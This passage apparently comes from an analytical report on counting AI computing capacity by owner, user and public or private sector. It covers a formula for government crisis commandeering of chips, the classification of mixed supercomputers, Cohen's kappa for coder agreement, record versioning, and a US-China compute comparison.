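Counting by owner would give a total of about 395,000, not hugely different from 306,350. But OpenAI, which contributes the most in a count by user, would be near the bottom. An analyst who wants to know which laboratories could train the largest models should count by user. Counting by owner is better for deciding who would receive an emergency order, because the owner usually runs the machines.

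### A formula for crisis command

The 6.1 million under crisis command is a ceiling. It assumes that the government issues an order, that every company obeys and that every chip is useful at once. A more realistic figure multiplies three quantities:

expected usable capacity = capacity × probability that an order is issued and obeyed × fraction usable in time

The analyst needs to define each term before assigning it a number. Capacity should include only what the government has the legal power to commandeer, which usually excludes chips in other countries. The probability depends on the kind of crisis the analyst assumes, since a government is much more likely to commandeer data centres in a war than in a recession. The analyst also needs to set a deadline for what counts as "in time".

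The probability is easier to judge if an analyst first estimates the chance that the government issues an order, then the chance that the companies would obey it. The example below assumes a major war and a 30-day deadline. For simplicity, it also assumes that all the laboratories' chips are within the government's reach. The percentages are chosen to show how the formula works and are not estimates of what the US government would do.

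| | Low assumptions | High assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (H100e) | 6,127,000 | 6,127,000 |
| Chance that the government issues an order | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that the companies obey | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of both | 10% | 81% |
| Fraction usable within 30 days | 10% | 60% |
| **Expected usable capacity (H100e)** | **61,270** | **2,977,722** |

The high answer is 49 times the low one, and nearly all of this uncertainty is about law, politics and engineering. Better chip counts would hardly narrow the gap, because the highest possible figure for the five laboratories' computing power, 8.8 million, is only about twice the lowest, 4.3 million.

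The result is also an average of very different outcomes. Under the low assumptions, the figure of 61,270 H100e combines a 10% chance that the government gets about 613,000 with a 90% chance that it gets none. A military planner would find the probability and the usable amount more useful than their product, so a report should give the two separately before multiplying them.

Rehearsals would be better evidence of the usable fraction than how much a government has taken in the past. If a cloud company had practised moving its customers off 20,000 of its 100,000 H100e within 30 days, 20% would be a reasonable starting value for that company. An estimate from past use could be misleadingly low, because a government may not have needed everything it could take. The United States called up 18 of about 450 reserve aircraft in 2021, or 4%, but it may have needed only 18.

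The formula relies on guesses, but it at least lets a critic see which number to dispute. Putting the full 6.1 million in the public column is also a guess, because it assumes that both the probability and the usable fraction are 100%. Leaving the capacity out altogether sets the result to zero. The formula's result should appear in print as "about 3 million", since 2,977,722 implies more precision than the guesses support.

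### Mixed cases in the 2019–2025 supercomputer data

Hybrid cases matter much less in the best historical data. Only about 5% of the AI supercomputer performance that Pilz and colleagues recorded for 2025 was in systems that are partly private and partly public. Moving that 5% around gives:

| Treatment of mixed systems in 2025 | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Separate category | 80% | 15% |
| All private | 85% | 15% |
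| All public | 80% | 20% |
| Split equally | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| Left out | 84% | 16% |

In 2019 the mixed category was too small to show up in rounded figures, so the public share was about 60% however mixed systems were classified. By 2025 it had fallen to between 15% and 20%, and private owners had at least four times as much as public ones under every treatment of mixed systems.

Gaps in the data could lower the public share by more than 10 percentage points, while counting every mixed system as public would raise it by only 5. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. If every missing machine were private, the public share of the world total would be 1.5–3%, or 2–4% with the mixed systems included. That is an extreme case, because governments also have unannounced machines.

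The size of the mixed category may also depend heavily on how one system is labeled. Epoch AI's table includes an anonymous Chinese system of about 30,000 H100e, marked public/private, that began operating in December 2024. It would be about 4% of the whole dataset by 16-bit performance, the measure Pilz and colleagues used for their shares. If their calculation included it, it made up most of the mixed category. Outsiders can't check the label because the system is anonymous.

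### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

Two careful people can label the same cluster differently. Epoch AI's table lists a rumoured cluster of 100,000 chips in the Middle East as private, with a note that it is probably the one Microsoft is running for G42, an Abu Dhabi company. The table also lists a cluster belonging to G42 and Microsoft as public/private. If the two entries describe the same cluster, it has two sector labels.

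To find such problems, two people should code every record from the same documents without seeing each other's answers. They can then measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance. Suppose they classify 20 companies:

| | Coder B: private | Coder B: public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: private | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Coder A: public | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 20 |

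They agree on 16 of the 20 companies, or 80%. But both coders choose "private" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they picked at random in those proportions:

- chance that both say private: 15/20 × 13/20 = 48.75%
- chance that both say public: 5/20 × 7/20 = 8.75%
- agreement expected by chance: 57.5%

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

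(0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.53 is "moderate", which is not good enough for a published total. The coders should look at the four companies they coded differently and find the rule that caused the disagreement. Coder B may, for example, have treated any state veto as control. They should then rewrite the rule and code all 20 companies again.

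Kappa can mislead when almost every company is private, as is common in AI. Suppose the coders agree that 18 of 20 companies are private, and each classifies a different one of the other two as public. They agree on 90% of the companies, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. A report should therefore give the percentage agreement as well.

Neither number reflects how much capacity each company has. Four disagreements about companies with 10,000 H100e each could move the total by 40,000 H100e, while one disagreement about OpenAI could move it by 1.7 million. It helps to list each disagreement with the company's capacity. If the coders still can't agree on a company after discussing it, its capacity belongs in the high estimate of the public total but not the low one.

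### Keeping old records

When a firm's details change, an analyst should close the old record with an end date and add a new one. Overwriting the old record would make earlier totals impossible to reproduce.

The user field will probably change most often. For example, xAI, now part of SpaceX, has rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. If nothing else had changed since December 2025, the rental would have raised Anthropic's total by user by about 300,000 H100e, to 1.49 million, and lowered SpaceXAI's to 315,000. The five laboratories' combined total would have stayed the same.

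Capacity figures also need frequent updates. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. At that rate, a 5% government stake that represented 87,000 H100e in December 2025 would represent about 350,000 a year later, even if the government bought no more shares. Comparing one laboratory's 2025 figure with another's 2026 figure would therefore be misleading.

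New evidence can also change a record even when the holding stays the same. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents about how the US government got its Intel stake. According to *政府零成本获英特尔近10%股权 董事会压力下妥协* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网, the documents come from a shareholder lawsuit. They show that Commerce Department officials would release $5.7 billion only if the government received the shares and warrants, and that Intel's board had hoped to renegotiate.

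This is much better evidence of state pressure than President Trump's own account of the deal. Intel's record should include a dated note about it, but the classification should stay the same. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026, so the note may soon need another revision.

### When the criterion changes the ranking

If every criterion puts the same holder first, a report can give one headline figure and put the alternatives in a table. In the supercomputer data, for example, private owners lead however one classifies the mixed systems. If the order depends on the criterion, the report should give the range and identify the criterion that produces each end.

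A comparison of the American and Chinese governments needs a range. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by then. It put the share of the five largest American owners at 71%, or about 14 million. If each government could command all its own companies' chips, the United States would lead by about 14 to 1.

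Counting by control could reverse the order. The US government controls none of those five companies, so its total would exclude their 14 million H100e and include only the machines it owns, such as El Capitan. The Chinese state's total would include its own machines and whatever part of the 1 million belongs to companies it controls. Epoch AI's data don't show how large that part is, so they aren't enough to determine which government would come first.

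An accurate headline for this comparison would be "The United States leads by about 14 to 1 if governments can command their companies; if they can't, the order is unknown". Averaging the results from the two criteria would hide the disagreement and describe neither peacetime nor a crisis.
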